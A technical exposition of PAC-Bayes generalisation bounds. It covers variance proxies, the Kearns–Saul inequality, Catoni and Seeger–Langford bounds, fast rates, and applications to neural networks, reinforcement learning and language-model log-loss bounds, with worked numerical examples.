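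This method also works for linear regression with the full Gaussian prior. The one-sided proxy for the loss in Germain and colleagues' experiment is v(w)²/8. At n = 100,000, v(w) is close to the noise variance, 1/9, under their posterior, and Casado and colleagues' bound limits the gap to 0.0016. But a user cannot calculate v(w) without knowing w* and the noise variance. If the user knows only that ‖w*‖ ≤ 1/2 and that the noise variance is at most 1/9, then v(w) ≤ (‖w‖ + 1/2)² + 1/9, and the bound on the gap rises to 0.016. The restricted prior gives 0.033 with the same ln(n/δ) term.

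### Predictors with different ranges

Haddouche and colleagues (2020) allowed each predictor's loss to have its own finite range, C(θ). By Hoeffding's lemma, σ²(θ) = C(θ)²/4 is then a valid proxy, and averaging over the prior gives

Ψ(λ,n) ≤ ln E_π exp(λ²C(θ)²/(8n)).

Casado and colleagues object that the range function in Haddouche and colleagues' bound affects only the prior, so it cannot lead to a better posterior.

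*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* uses a similar assumption as a step towards bounds for a single predictor at the posterior mean. It assumes that the outputs of predictor θ have norm at most a(θ) on all allowed inputs. It also assumes that the loss is L-Lipschitz in the output and has the same value at output zero for every label. The loss of predictor θ then stays within L·a(θ) of that shared value, so its variance proxy is L²a(θ)².

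For a linear predictor with m weights and inputs of norm at most M, a(w) = M‖w‖. Under a Gaussian prior, the average has a closed form:

Ψ(λ,n) ≤ −(m/2)·ln(1 − λ²L²M²s_π²/n), for λ < √n/(LMs_π).

The upper limit on λ now grows like √n, whereas for the squared loss it stayed at 1/c. The range of this loss grows in proportion to ‖w‖, which gives the exponent λ²L²M²‖w‖²/(2n), and with λ fixed this exponent shrinks as n grows. For the squared loss, the exponent that decides whether Ψ is finite is λs_x²‖w‖², which does not depend on n.

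The paper sets λ = √n/(LMs_π√(m + 1)), which bounds Ψ/λ by LMs_π√(m + 1)/(2√n). It notes that this square-root dependence on the dimension improves on Haddouche and colleagues' result. However, this λ does not depend on the KL divergence. With L = M = 1, m = 20, s_π = 0.1, n = 10,000, and a Gaussian posterior that has the prior's variance and a mean of norm 1, the divergence is 50, as in the running example. The paper's λ is then 218 and bounds the gap by 0.245, while λ = 875 would bound it by 0.077.

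For the same posterior, the average of σ²(θ) is 1.2, and the bound with E_ρ σ²(θ) limits the gap to 0.113 at its best λ. Averaging over the prior is better here because the posterior's weights are much larger than is typical under the prior. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula,

E_ρ[λ²σ²(θ)/(2n)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π exp(λ²σ²(θ)/(2n)),

so the posterior average can exceed the prior term by at most the KL divergence. In the other direction there is no such limit, since the prior term can be infinite when the posterior average is small.

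## What does the variance proxy hide about the variance?

If a classifier errs on 1% of examples, its 0–1 loss has variance 0.0099. Hoeffding's lemma gives this loss a variance proxy of 0.25, the same as for a classifier that guesses at random. A bound based on that proxy is much too loose for an accurate classifier. It also shrinks only as 1/√n, even when the true generalisation gap shrinks as 1/n.

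### The smallest possible proxy

Let G be the cumulant generating function of a sub-Gaussian variable X, and for t ≠ 0 let

h(t) = 2G(t)/t².

A number σ² is a valid proxy exactly when h(t) ≤ σ² for every t, so the smallest valid proxy is the supremum of h. Expanding G around t = 0 gives

h(t) = Var(X) + κ₃t/3 + κ₄t²/12 + …,

where κ₃ = E(X − EX)³ and κ₄ = E(X − EX)⁴ − 3Var(X)². As t goes to zero, h(t) approaches Var(X). No valid proxy can therefore be smaller than the variance.

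X is called strictly sub-Gaussian if its smallest variance proxy equals its variance. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019) derive two necessary conditions for this from the expansion in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*. First, κ₃ must be zero, because otherwise h rises above the variance on one side of t = 0. Second, with κ₃ = 0, κ₄ must be zero or negative, so the kurtosis is at most 3, its value for a normal distribution.

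A normal variable is strictly sub-Gaussian because its h is constant. A fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1 is also strictly sub-Gaussian, because its h(t) = 2·ln cosh(t/2)/t² is largest at t = 0, where it equals the variance of 1/4. Hoeffding's lemma also gives a proxy of 1/4.

For several standard distributions, including the Bernoulli, binomial, beta and triangular, Arbel and colleagues show that strict sub-Gaussianity is equivalent to symmetry about the mean. Barreto, Marchal and Arbel (2024), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for truncated Gaussian and exponential random variables*, find the same equivalence for truncated normal variables and show that truncated exponential variables are never strictly sub-Gaussian. The equivalence does not hold for every distribution. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10% of examples and each is right on half of those. The difference between their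 losses is then −1 or 1 with probability 0.05 each, and otherwise 0. This distribution is symmetric, but its variance is 0.10 and its smallest proxy is 0.17. According to *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025), such a variable is strictly sub-Gaussian only if each outer value has probability at least 1/6.

Losses are often skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. κ₃ is then positive, so for t near zero, h(t) is above the variance when t is positive and below it when t is negative. An upper bound on the risk uses only negative t, so it may not need the larger proxy.

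### The 0–1 loss

For a 0–1 loss with error rate p, the smallest proxy that works for both signs of t is

(1 − 2p)/(2 ln((1 − p)/p)),

with the value 1/4 at p = 1/2. This is the Kearns–Saul inequality, which Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul published in 1998.

| Error rate p | Variance | Smallest two-sided proxy | Hoeffding's proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
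| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.107 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.072 | 0.25 |

Evaluating h at t* = 2 ln((1 − p)/p) shows that no smaller proxy works. There, E exp(t*ℓ) = (1 − p) + p((1 − p)/p)² = (1 − p)/p, whose logarithm is t*/2. Subtracting the mean term pt* gives G(t*) = t*(1/2 − p), so h(t*) = (1 − 2p)/t*, which is the formula above. Tilting by t* exchanges the probabilities of the two outcomes, as *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) points out, so a classifier with p = 0.01 is wrong 99% of the time under the tilted distribution.

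Showing that h is no larger anywhere else is harder. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, could not complete the proof that Kearns and Saul had sketched, so they found another. They fix s, set t = 2s·ln((1 − p)/p) and treat the difference between the two sides of the inequality as a function of p. The difference and its slope are both zero at p = 1/2, and its second derivative is a square, so the difference is never negative. They left open whether h has a single peak, which Arbel and colleagues later proved. Schlemm (2014), in *The Kearns–Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions*, gives another direct proof, and *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) gives one based on information theory.

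The two-sided proxy stays large at low error rates because it has to cover the rare mistakes. With probability p, the loss is 1 − p above its mean. The sub-Gaussian tail bound must allow for this, so exp(−(1 − p)²/(2σ²)) ≥ p, or

σ² ≥ (1 − p)²/(2 ln(1/p)).

At p = 0.01, this argument shows that the variance proxy is at least 0.106. As mistakes become rarer, the variance falls in proportion to p, but the proxy falls only like 1/ln(1/p).

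An upper bound on the risk needs only the one-sided proxy, which is at most p by the second-moment argument for non-negative losses. Berend and Kontorovich also prove a refinement of the Kearns–Saul inequality. Applied to correct answers instead of mistakes, it shows that the one-sided proxy equals the variance, p(1 − p), when p ≤ 1/2.

Even a two-sided bound may not need the full proxy if λ is fixed. With n = 10,000 and λ = 2,059, the proof uses only t = ±0.206, far from t* = 9.19. The paper on convex-order comparison shows that if t is restricted to an interval that does not reach t*, the endpoint nearest t* determines the smallest proxy. For p = 0.01 and |t| ≤ 0.206, the smallest proxy is 0.0106, barely above the variance.

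### The cost at low error

In the running example, n = 10,000 and K = 53.0. If the posterior's average empirical risk is 0.01, Hoeffding's proxy limits the gap to 0.0515, which gives an upper bound of 0.0615 on the risk. Most of that bound comes from the gap.

To use the one-sided proxy, put σ²(θ) = R(θ) into the bound for predictor-dependent proxies:

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + K/λ + λ·E_ρ R/(2n).

The unknown risk is now on both sides, but for λ < 2n we can solve for it:

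E_ρ R ≤ (E_ρ r + K/λ)/(1 − λ/(2n)).

The best λ is about 6,280, three times the value for Hoeffding's proxy, and the bound is 0.027. This does not yet account for choosing λ after seeing the data. The two-sided Kearns–Saul proxy would give 0.050 under the same conditions, so most of the improvement comes from controlling only the side that the bound needs.

### Catoni's bound

Catoni avoids the quadratic by keeping the exact exponential moment of the 0–1 loss. For a fixed predictor with risk R(θ),

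E_S exp(−λ r(θ)) = (1 − R(θ)·(1 − exp(−λ/n)))ⁿ.

Define Φ(p) = −(n/λ)·ln(1 − p(1 − exp(−λ/n))). The right-hand side is then exp(−λΦ(R(θ))), so

E_S exp(λ(Φ(R(θ)) − r(θ))) = 1.

The rest of the proof is the usual one, with Φ(R) in place of R. The exponential moment is exactly 1 for every predictor, so its logarithm is zero and no unknown term remains. Φ is convex, which means that Φ(E_ρ R) is at most E_ρ Φ(R). Inverting Φ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all ρ at once,

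E_ρ R ≤ [1 − exp(−(λ·E_ρ r + K)/n)]/[1 − exp(−λ/n)].

Catoni used a Bernstein bound in earlier versions and found that keeping the exact formula was simpler and tighter. The bound also holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because a 0–1 loss has the largest exponential moment for a given mean.

In the running example, the bound is 0.039 at λ = 2,059, the best value for Hoeffding's proxy, so removing the quadratic improves the bound even without changing λ. The best λ for Catoni's bound is about 8,860, which gives 0.0239. As before, the user can try a grid of values. Catoni's theorem uses the powers of a fixed number α and gives the k-th power a share 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the failure probability. With α = 2, λ = 8,192 gives 0.0249, including the correction for the grid.

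If the posterior makes no training mistakes, the bound keeps falling as λ grows, and its limit is

E_ρ R ≤ 1 − exp(−K/n) ≤ K/n.

This is 0.0053 in the running example, a tenth of the 0.0515 from Hoeffding's proxy.

### The Seeger–Langford bound

The Seeger–Langford bound also uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of mistakes, but it contains no λ. It compares the empirical risk with the risk through the KL divergence between two coin tosses,

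kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

kl(E_ρ r‖E_ρ R) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The bound on the risk is the largest value of E_ρ R that satisfies this inequality, which a computer can find by bisection. The form with 2√n comes from *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013; first version 2004).

The proof applies the change of measure to h(θ) = n·kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)). For a fixed predictor with risk p, the probability of k mistakes is C(n,k)·pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k examples it gets wrong. The exponential of h in that case is

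(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ/(pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ).

When we multiply the two, p cancels. The exponential moment is therefore the same for every error rate strictly between 0 and 1:

Σₖ C(n,k)·(k/n)ᵏ(1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Maurer shows that this sum is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. At n = 10,000 the sum is about 126. Markov's inequality and the convexity of kl complete the proof.

For the running example, the right-hand side is 0.00583, and the risk is at most 0.0248. Unlike the 0.0239 from Catoni's bound at its best λ, this guarantee is valid without a further correction for choosing λ.

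McAllester's square-root bound follows from this one by Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which puts Hoeffding's quadratic back in. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* derives a more informative approximation. With A = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ))/n, it is

E_ρ R ≤ E_ρ r + √(2A·E_ρ r) + A.

The running example gives 0.0266. The square root now contains the empirical risk, so that term disappears when there are no training mistakes.

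### Which comparison is best?

Catoni's bound and the Seeger–Langford bound are both cases of a general theorem, whose proof applies the change of measure to n·Δ(r(θ), R(θ)). Here Δ is a convex function, called a comparator, that measures the discrepancy between the empirical risk r(θ) and the risk R(θ). *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for a loss between 0 and 1 and any given sample and posterior, no comparator gives a tighter bound than Catoni's at its best λ. It also proves that, with that λ, Catoni's bound equals the Seeger–Langford bound without the ln(2√n) term.

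Nobody has proved that the bound without this term is valid in general, since the best λ depends on the sample. But the result limits how much a better comparator could improve the bound. In the running example, it could lower the bound from 0.0248 to 0.0239 at best. The difference matters more for small samples. In one of Foong and colleagues' settings, with n = 30, δ = 0.1, an empirical risk of 0.02 and a divergence of 1, the bound is 0.232 with the logarithm and 0.161 without it.

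They also compared these bounds with test-set bounds, which hold out some data to check a finished predictor. In synthetic classification tasks with 30 or 60 examples, they optimised the prior, the posterior and the comparator together. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, which uses the same kl function, but not with the test-set bound computed directly from binomial probabilities. For one mistake on 30 test examples and δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound on the error rate is 0.153 and the binomial one is 0.124. A bound that keeps the exact exponential moment is still somewhat loose, because Markov's inequality only gives an upper limit on the tail probability.

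*Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (Hellström and Guedj, 2023) extends the question to unbounded losses. If a known function bounds the cumulant generating function, the best comparator is that function's convex conjugate, up to a logarithmic term in the PAC-Bayes case. This conjugate is kl(q‖p) for a bounded loss and (q − p)²/(2σ²) for a sub-Gaussian loss. Setting the sub-Gaussian comparator equal to K/n recovers the gap σ√(2K/n), so a user who knows only σ² cannot improve on the square-root bound by changing the comparator. The improvement at low error comes from knowing that a 0–1 loss with a small mean also has a small variance.

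### Slow and fast rates

With a fixed proxy σ², the term λσ²/(2n) shrinks only if λ grows more slowly than n, and for fixed K the best possible order of the gap is √(K/n), called the slow rate. If the risk itself serves as the proxy, that term becomes λ·E_ρ R/(2n), and we can move it to the left-hand side even when λ is proportional to n. With no training mistakes and λ = n, the risk is at most 2K/n. Bounds of order K/n are called fast-rate bounds.

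If even the best predictor θ* makes mistakes, the variance of the loss does not go to zero, but we can still get a fast rate for the excess risk R(θ) − R(θ*). The relevant variable is the excess loss

D = ℓ(θ,z) − ℓ(θ*,z).

For the 0–1 loss, D is zero whenever the two classifiers are both right or both wrong. A Bernstein condition requires, for some constant C and every θ,

E[D²] ≤ C·(R(θ) − R(θ*)).

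Some authors state the condition with the variance of D instead of E[D²]. Suppose θ* is the true labelling rule in a two-class problem, but each label is flipped with probability 0.1. When θ and θ* disagree, θ* matches the observed label 90% of the time and θ matches it 10% of the time. Each disagreement therefore adds 0.8 to the excess loss on average, while D² is always 1, so the condition holds with C = 1/0.8 = 1.25. C would be larger if the flip probability were closer to 0.5.

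To see how the condition gives a fast rate, take 0 < t ≤ 1. Since |D| ≤ 1, exp(−tD) is at most 1 − tD + t²D². Taking expectations and using ln y ≤ y − 1 gives

ln E exp(t(ED − D)) ≤ t²E[D²] ≤ Ct²·(R(θ) − R(θ*)).

With t = λ/n, the usual proof yields

(1 − Cλ/n)·(E_ρ R − R(θ*)) ≤ E_ρ r − r(θ*) + K/λ.

Now choose λ = n/(2C), which is proportional to n and does not depend on K. The result is

E_ρ R − R(θ*) ≤ 2(E_ρ r − r(θ*)) + 4CK/n.

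If the posterior does at least as well as θ* on the sample, its excess risk is at most 4CK/n. With C = 1.25 and K = 53.0, this bound is 0.0265 at n = 10,000 and 0.0066 at n = 40,000. Because D lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives it a variance proxy of 1, and the bounds from that proxy are 0.103 and 0.051 at the same sample sizes.

The user cannot calculate r(θ*), so this inequality does not certify the posterior's risk. A certificate would also have to estimate R(θ*), which is 0.1 in the example. That estimate would average n losses with variance 0.09, so it would fluctuate by about 0.3/√n. Alquier notes that empirical PAC-Bayes bounds have the rate 1/√n except in the noiseless case, where R(θ*) = 0. His fast-rate theorem is an oracle inequality with λ proportional to n, and he proves it without using an empirical bound.

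Rates between 1/√n and 1/n are also possible. Under a margin assumption with parameter κ ≥ 1, Alquier reports oracle inequalities with the rate n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). This rate is 1/n for κ = 1 and n^(−2/3) for κ = 2, and it approaches 1/√n as κ grows.

### Gibbs posteriors in singular models

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a fast rate for models in which many parameter values give the same predictions. These models are called singular, and they include neural networks and matrix factorisations. The inverse temperature is λ = ωn for a fixed ω. Their condition on the excess loss D, with mean ED = R(θ) − R(θ*), is

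ln E exp(ω(D − ED)) ≤ ω²L·(R(θ) − R(θ*))/2 for |ω| ≤ 1/(2b).

This is the sub-Gaussian inequality on a limited interval, with a variance proxy equal to L times the excess risk. It covers some unbounded losses, including the squared loss when predictions are bounded and noise is sub-Gaussian.

Their proof applies the change of measure twice. One application, with negative ω in the condition, bounds the Gibbs posterior's excess risk by an expression that involves the empirical risk. The other, with positive ω, replaces that empirical risk with the true risk. For 0 < ω < min(2/L, 1/(2b)), the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

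2/((1 − ωL/2)·ωn) × [a ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀],

where C₀ does not depend on n. The number a is the real log canonical threshold, and m ≥ 1 is a whole number called its multiplicity. Roughly, the prior probability of an excess risk below ε shrinks like ε^a as ε goes to zero. In a regular model with d parameters, a = d/2. In a singular model it can be much smaller, because the prior gives more weight to the neighbourhood of the best predictors.

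One of their examples is completing a partly observed matrix. Suppose a 1,000 × 50 matrix has rank 2 and we model it as a product of two factors with inner dimension 10. The model has 10,500 parameters, so d/2 = 5,250, but their formula gives a = 1,240. For ReLU networks, a is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained network is.

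The constants limit what these bounds guarantee at practical sample sizes. For the squared loss with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise with variance proxy 1, L is 36. The factor in front of the bracket is then at least 144/n, so at n = 10,000 each unit of a adds at least about 0.13 to the bound. In the matrix example, a ln n is about 11,400 at that sample size, but the constant in the bracket has order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, where H is the inner dimension and d₁ and d₂ are the matrix dimensions. H²(d₁ + d₂) alone is 105,000, so the constant could easily outweigh a ln n. More generally, Catoni advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first because the asymptotically better ones have looser constants.

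### When Hoeffding's quadratic loses little

The table shows the risk bound in the running example for different empirical risks. The columns for Hoeffding's proxy and Catoni's bound use the best λ but omit the penalty for choosing it, while the Seeger–Langford column includes every term.

| Empirical risk | Hoeffding's proxy | Catoni, best λ | Seeger–Langford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0515 | 0.0053 | 0.0058 |
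| 0.01 | 0.0615 | 0.0239 | 0.0248 |
| 0.10 | 0.1515 | 0.1337 | 0.1355 |
| 0.30 | 0.3515 | 0.3485 | 0.3509 |
| 0.45 | 0.5015 | 0.5014 | 0.5039 |

When the error rate is near one half, Hoeffding's quadratic loses almost nothing, because the variance is close to 1/4. At an empirical risk of 0.45, a user who had guessed K well and fixed λ in advance would get a better guarantee from the quadratic than from the Seeger–Langford bound. The Seeger–Langford bound treats the loss more exactly, but its logarithmic term outweighs that gain.

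K also has to be small relative to n. The best λ/n is then small, where the quadratic is close to the exact cumulant generating function of a nearly fair coin. If K were n/2 at an empirical risk of 0.45, the quadratic would give a bound of 0.95 and the exact formula 0.87.

At low error rates, the quadratic stays loose relative to the exact formula even when K/n is small. For an empirical risk of 0.01, it overstates the gap by a factor that approaches √(0.25/0.0099) ≈ 5 as K/n goes to zero. The absolute difference does become small. With a million examples and K still at 53.0, the quadratic bounds the risk by 0.0151 and the exact formula by 0.0111.

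## How is the variance proxy obtained for neural networks and language models?

A PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network requires a value for σ², but nobody knows the distribution of images or text well enough to derive one. Researchers have estimated σ² from data, derived it from a limit on the loss, or replaced it with a quantity they can observe. If the loss is unbounded, an estimate of σ² alone is not enough to guarantee that the bound holds.

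### Why a sample cannot certify a proxy

Suppose a predictor's loss is M with probability 1/n² and zero otherwise. With n = 10,000, a sample contains the large loss with probability about 1/n, so about 9,999 samples in 10,000 contain only zeros. The risk is M/n², which is 1 for M = 10⁸ and 100 for M = 10¹⁰. The variance is about M²/n², so any valid proxy is at least about 10⁸ in the first case and 10¹² in the second.

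Any procedure that calculates a proxy from the n observed losses must return some number when all the losses are zero, and we can choose M so that the true proxy is larger. The procedure is then wrong on 9,999 samples in 10,000. Collecting more data does not help, because for every n there is a loss of this kind whose large value M the sample will probably miss. A separate test set has the same weakness, since its average loss would also be zero. Estimating E[ℓ²] and using it as a one-sided proxy does not solve the problem, because the accuracy of that estimate depends on still higher moments.

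A known upper bound on the loss rules out the example by bounding M. Without one, the user has to assume something about the losses that the sample does not show.

The exponential moment is difficult to estimate even for well-behaved losses. The natural estimate averages exp(t(R − ℓ)) over the sample. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so if D is the largest observed value of R − ℓ, the estimated proxy at t is at most 2D/t. For a normal loss with variance 1, the true proxy is 1 at every t. But D is typically about 3.9 in a sample of 10,000, so the estimate is at most about 0.77 at t = 10 and 0.39 at t = 20. The true moment at these values of t comes mostly from losses too rare to appear in the sample.

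Ordinary sampling error is less serious because a small safety margin can cover it, which is not true of a loss like M. Even a slightly low proxy can invalidate the formal guarantee, but raising the estimate by 1% loosens the bound on the gap by only 0.5%.

### Estimated proxies for image classifiers

*Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* trains networks by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound on the log loss. The prior is a Gaussian centred on the network's random initial weights. To estimate the moment constant, which corresponds to σ²/2, the method draws ten networks from the prior and averages the exponentials over the training examples. The paper warns that this average becomes too noisy for large t and recommends a maximum t of 10 or 20.

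For comparison, the paper also estimates a two-sided sub-Gaussian constant, but only for t between −1 and 1, because the calculation failed when t could be any real number. It cautions that the estimate may be too low, since leaving out values of t can only reduce the constant. A bound with λ ≤ n needs only t between −1 and 0, so the restriction would not matter for such a bound if the estimates on that interval were reliable.

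Even with a constant that may be too low, the sub-Gaussian bound was 5.17 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes. The untrained network had a test loss of 2.30, or ln 10, which is the loss from giving every class the same probability. The bound hardly fell during training.

The paper's own method requires the moment condition only on the side needed for an upper bound, for |t| between 0.5 and 10, and lets the constant depend on the prior's variance. This constant is much smaller near the best settings, which allows a larger λ and so puts less weight on staying close to the prior. The method reached 85.5% test accuracy, compared with 78.5% for training with the sub-Gaussian bound. It improved accuracy by 4.0 and 2.6 percentage points on two deeper networks.

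These accuracies are evidence about a training method and do not validate the bound. If the network does not fit its data after the first stage of training, a second stage minimises the training loss without the bound. The theorem also contains Germain and colleagues' mistake of averaging over the prior one example at a time, and the counterexample with a million noisy predictors refutes the theorem at t = 1.

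### The moment term in cold posteriors

Cold posteriors, which have λ above n, often predict better than the Bayesian posterior. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* examines whether a PAC-Bayes bound would also favour them, using three regression datasets and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

The posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, and λ affects only its width. For d weights and a prior variance s_π², the posterior variance is

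1/(λh/(nd) + 1/s_π²),

where h measures the curvature of the training loss. A larger λ therefore gives a narrower posterior. The prior has the same centre, which comes from one part of the data, while a separate part serves to set the variance and calculate the bound. This keeps the KL divergence small and the prior independent of the sample in the bound.

The paper first derives a formula for Ψ by dropping the empirical risk from the exponent, as Germain and colleagues did. This formula holds only for λ below a limit that does not grow with n, so it does not cover cold posteriors. The paper then estimates Ψ by averaging over random draws of predictors and data, using a large extra dataset in place of the true distribution. With this estimate, the bound followed the test log loss closely as λ changed. Both kept falling beyond λ = n, until the posterior was almost a single predictor.

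The quadratic would instead contribute λσ²/(2n) to the bound, which is 5σ² at λ = 10n and keeps growing with λ. For a single predictor with a non-negative loss, the exact term Ψ/λ never exceeds the predictor's risk. Increasing λ can therefore keep reducing K/λ without making the moment term grow indefinitely.

However, the estimated curve is also probably too low. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a random average is on average below the logarithm of its expectation, and the difference is largest when a few rare draws dominate the average, as they do for large λ. Part of the fall beyond λ = n may come from this bias. The paper acknowledges that it does not bound the estimation error, so its results show that the estimated bound and the test loss move together, without certifying either.

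### A proxy from dependence between steps

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions according to a policy, and each action affects the situations that come next. The steps of one run, or trajectory, are therefore dependent. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* derives a variance proxy that accounts for this dependence and uses the resulting bound during training.

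Let each reward lie between 0 and R_max, and let a discount factor γ < 1 reduce the weight of later rewards, so that step h has weight γ^(h−1). In an average over T trajectories, the reward at step h of one trajectory can change the result by at most γ^(h−1)·R_max/T. If all steps were independent, a quarter of the sum of the squares of these limits would be a valid proxy for the average return. For dependent steps, an inequality due to Daniel Paulin multiplies it by τ, a normalised mixing time that measures how long the process takes to forget its starting state. With H steps per trajectory, this gives

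b² = τ·R_max²(1 − γ^(2H))/(4T(1 − γ²)).

Here b² takes the place of σ²/n. The squared-exponential-moment argument with t = 1/2 then limits the gap to 2b√(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(√2/δ)).

The training algorithm, PB-SAC, recalculates this bound every 20,000 steps from 100 new trajectories of 500 steps each, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. On four simulated robots, its returns were comparable to those of the standard algorithm it modifies, and the certified returns rose as the policies improved.

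The user has to estimate τ, and the paper estimates it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades. It checks this against other signals and keeps the largest estimate so far, because too small a value makes the certificate overconfident. But τ depends on the worst pair of starting states, so a state from which the agent recovers slowly can make τ large even if it never occurs in the data.

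The paper also tests fixed values of τ from 1 to 1,000. Raising τ across this range multiplies the amount subtracted from the observed return by 31.6. If all 100 trajectories were used to compute the certificate and the posterior equalled the prior, this amount would grow from 1.2·R_max to 36.5·R_max, compared with a largest possible discounted return of 99.3·R_max. The value 1 is lower than the paper's definition allows, since even independent steps give τ = 4.

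A simpler proxy does not involve τ. The trajectories are independent, so we can treat each one as a single example whose return lies between 0 and 99.3·R_max. Hoeffding's lemma then gives a subtraction of 16.2·R_max under the same conditions. The proxy based on the mixing time is better only if τ is below about 196.

This simpler argument also avoids a problem with reused data. When a different policy generated a trajectory, the method weights the trajectory's whole return by how likely the new policy was to produce it. Changing the last action can change that weight, and therefore every weighted reward in the trajectory. The paper's derivation accounts only for a change in the last reward, so it does not justify b² for reused data.

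### Bounding the log loss of a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of size V. Its log loss is unbounded unless these probabilities have a floor. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, observe that this loss has no obvious sub-Gaussian tail. They therefore change the model by mixing its predictions with a uniform distribution:

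p_smooth = (1 − α)·p_model + α/V.

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V and at most 1 − α + α/V. The log loss therefore lies in an interval of width

Δ = ln(1 + (1 − α)V/α),

and Hoeffding's lemma gives the variance proxy Δ²/4. Since p_smooth is at least (1 − α)·p_model, smoothing increases the loss on any token by at most −ln(1 − α). The table gives these quantities for V = 50,000.

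| Mixing weight α | Range Δ, in nats | Proxy Δ²/4 | Largest increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 29.3 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 42.4 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 59.4 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 17.7 | 78.6 | 0.001 |

The bound on the gap is Δ√(K/(2n)). The sum of this bound and the largest possible increase in loss is smallest at α ≈ √(K/(2n)). For K/n = 0.01, this α is 0.07 and the total is 1.02 nats, compared with 1.25 nats at α = 0.001 and 1.46 nats at α = 0.5. The bound is not very sensitive to α because the range Δ depends on α only logarithmically.

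Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example and use the average loss per token as its loss. Their prior gives more weight to models that compress to a smaller size, so K is roughly that size in nats. They count α as one of the model's parameters, so they can optimise it after training.

For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the bound was 12.12 bits per token, which is below the 15.62 bits of uniform guessing. The compressed model's validation loss was 10.53, and it often produced ungrammatical text. The uncompressed model predicted far better, with a validation loss of 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, too high to guarantee that it beats uniform guessing.

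### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, increase n by counting each token as a data point. The tokens in a document are dependent, so the exponential moment no longer splits into a product of expectations. But given the earlier tokens, the loss on the next one lies in a known interval of width Δᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to its conditional distribution. Taking conditional expectations one token at a time, starting from the last, gives the same quadratic as for independent examples. This is Azuma's inequality, and the proxy is a quarter of the average of Δᵢ².

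A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bits each takes 140 billion bits, or 97 billion nats. With the 1.2 trillion tokens of their largest dataset, √(K/(2n)) is 0.20, so a loss range of 13 nats limits the generalisation gap to 2.6 nats. This is why they could obtain useful bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B without changing how the models were trained.

The guarantee covers the risk if the next token in each training context were drawn again. Unlike the usual risk, it does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because many different tokens could plausibly follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, their approximation to it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

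### Replacing the range with observed variation

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replace the proxy with a quantity calculated from the losses themselves. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on token i and mᵢ its conditional expectation given the context. Before seeing the token, we calculate a guess yᵢ, the average loss if the model's own predictions were correct. Suppose that ℓᵢ − yᵢ is always below a known number B, take 0 < t < 1/B, and write aᵢ = t(yᵢ − ℓᵢ), which is greater than −1. Since 1 + x ≤ exp(x),

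E[1 + aᵢ | context] = 1 + t(yᵢ − mᵢ) ≤ exp(t(yᵢ − mᵢ)).

With v(x) = x − ln(1 + x), the left-hand side is the conditional expectation of exp(aᵢ − v(aᵢ)), so we can rearrange the inequality as

E[exp(t(mᵢ − ℓᵢ) − v(aᵢ)) | context] ≤ 1.

The usual PAC-Bayes proof subtracts an assumed limit in the exponent, whereas here the subtracted term v(aᵢ) is observed. Multiplying over the tokens and applying Markov's inequality for each compressed model limits the average of mᵢ − ℓᵢ to

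κ/t + (1/(nt))·Σᵢ v(aᵢ), where κ = K/n.

For small x, v(x) is approximately x²/2. The second term is then about t/2 times the average of (ℓᵢ − yᵢ)², so the bound has the familiar form K/λ + λσ²/(2n), with t = λ/n and an observed average in place of σ². A grid of values for t lets the user choose t after seeing the data.

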